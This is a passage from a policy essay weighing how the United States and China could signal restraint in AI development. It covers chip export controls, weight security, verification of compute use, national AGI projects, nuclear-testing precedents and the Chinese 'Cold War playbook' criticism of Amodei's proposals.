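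The reasons Americans give for the controls matter too. In a 2025 filing supporting chip controls, Anthropic said that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Feith (2026), testifying to a Senate committee in favour of stronger rules, said America must win the AI race with China. A Chinese official who took both statements literally could reasonably see the controls as the start of a sprint to powerful AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that this winner-takes-all view of AI makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

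Washington could also trade chip controls for Chinese commitments, but only if it were prepared to ease the controls. The Soviet Union gave up its SS-20 missiles partly because NATO offered to remove its own missiles. Amodei's "holding the line" would rule out a similar exchange, so his plan uses the controls only to gain time. In January, by contrast, the US government approved sales of the H200 chip without announcing any Chinese commitment on AI safety in return.

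Export controls on chips will probably become less valuable as a bargaining tool. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, and China is also learning to make better chips. In one possible trade, America would sell China a limited number of chips that could report their location, for use in data centres that inspectors could visit. Beijing would have to trust the chips, and America would lose part of its lead, but America would be able to see some of China's computing power, which a complete ban doesn't allow.

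Protecting model weights is easier to justify. A country that planned to hold back would still need to protect its strongest models from theft. So would a country that signed an agreement, because a stolen model could help someone outside the agreement catch up. Better security would remove one way for China to close the gap, which might make it more anxious. Steady, announced improvements should worry China less than a sudden lockdown, since a government about to start a sprint would have good reason to lock down its laboratories first.

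The Institute for Progress wants the government to build a highly secure computing centre for sensitive models. It cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. Either would be small enough for a rival to see that it was not a Manhattan Project for AI. Evaluators inside the laboratories would also help, because a company could then protect its weights from theft while still letting others check its conduct.

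New data centres are harder to interpret, because America has ordinary reasons to build them and China is expanding too. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, according to the Institute for Progress, and added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. Fourteen American states are considering a temporary ban on new data centres, which would be unlikely in a national sprint.

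A rival should pay more attention to how companies use the chips. The institute says that leading companies use more computing power to develop new models than to serve the public, so switching every chip to development would less than double the computing power used for it. But if an agreement cut the share for development to 10%, a company that broke the agreement could increase that share tenfold in a few days by switching over the data centres that serve customers. An agreement to slow research therefore has to let each side check how the other uses its chips, and these checks become more important the more the agreement slows research.

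A secret state project to build superintelligence would look like a sprint because it would be very hard to explain as anything else. A company can say it needs a new data centre for its customers, but a government would have no such explanation for its hidden work. The project might not stay secret. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman told him. A rival that discovered the project would have reason to fear the worst and could not easily check how close it was to success.

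An open project would be less alarming, but its membership would matter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that a single project could reduce racing between companies and improve security, though it would also concentrate power. A project that left China out could still lead to racing or conflict. If the American government wanted its own project for safety research, it could announce it, publish a limit on its computing power and invite foreign inspectors. Congress would probably object to the inspectors, but without them Beijing would have to rely on America's own account of what the project was doing.

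The remaining preparation is to stay visibly ready to start again. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in secret, and the United States did not begin a full atmospheric series until April 1962. When President Kennedy asked the Senate to approve a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, he promised to keep the country ready to resume them promptly. The Soviet Union kept to the treaty anyway, and neither country tested in the atmosphere again.

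Readiness to resume AI development could work in the same way if restarting took a visible step. A country could keep its trained staff working on safety, store its latest models securely and let inspectors seal some of its chips, which it could then unseal at any time but not secretly. A restart would be more dangerous than a resumed nuclear test, because a few months of very fast AI research might give a country a decisive lead, while no single test in 1963 would have won the Cold War. The restart would have to be quick enough to discourage cheating but slow enough for the other country to respond, so readiness protects a country much better if it stops well short of superintelligence than if it stops at the last moment.

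### The "Cold War playbook" charge

Global Times attacked Amodei's plan within days. Its editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The editorial accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers, preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. It also said that leaving China out would make a loss of control more likely.

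State media had obvious reasons to attack an American company that wants tighter chip controls, but others had similar suspicions. In June The Decoder, a Western technology site, had used nearly the same phrase in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article about his earlier essay. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai also examined the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals. The Chinese government was less hostile than the newspaper, and began its AI dialogue with Washington that September.

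The charge about barriers is accurate. Amodei openly wants to restrict China's chips and keep the American lead as large as possible. The charge about governance is much weaker, because he calls for agreements with China and applauded the new incident channel. But he wants democracies to agree on standards among themselves first, so China could end up negotiating over rules that others had already written. The editorial's warning about loss of control also has some merit. Chinese laboratories will face many of the same dangers, and they could reduce them faster if American companies shared more of what they learn about safety.

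The best evidence against the charge is that Amodei would also restrict American companies. A government preparing to race ahead wouldn't ask Congress for a speed limit or let outside evaluators watch its laboratories. But by December Washington had tightened the chip controls, while the speed limit was still only a proposal and outside evaluation depended on the companies' consent. From Beijing, it looked as if only the part of the plan that restrained China had become policy.

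Washington could keep its controls and still answer the charge that it is trying to dominate. It could make limits on its own companies binding, let Chinese experts see evidence of compliance, and say how large a lead it wants and what would allow it to ease the controls. If America seeks the largest possible lead, no lead will ever be enough, so Beijing can't tell that aim from a bid for dominance. Beijing could more easily accept a limited lead of, say, a year, especially if it shrank as inspections improved and both countries approached a common ceiling.

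Friedman's objection still applies, because many in Congress would reject any plan that let China catch up, and Beijing might refuse even a temporary gap. One useful model from the Cold War is NATO's 1979 decision to announce its missiles together with an offer of talks that could make them unnecessary. Washington has told Beijing which chips it can't have without saying what China could do to get them.
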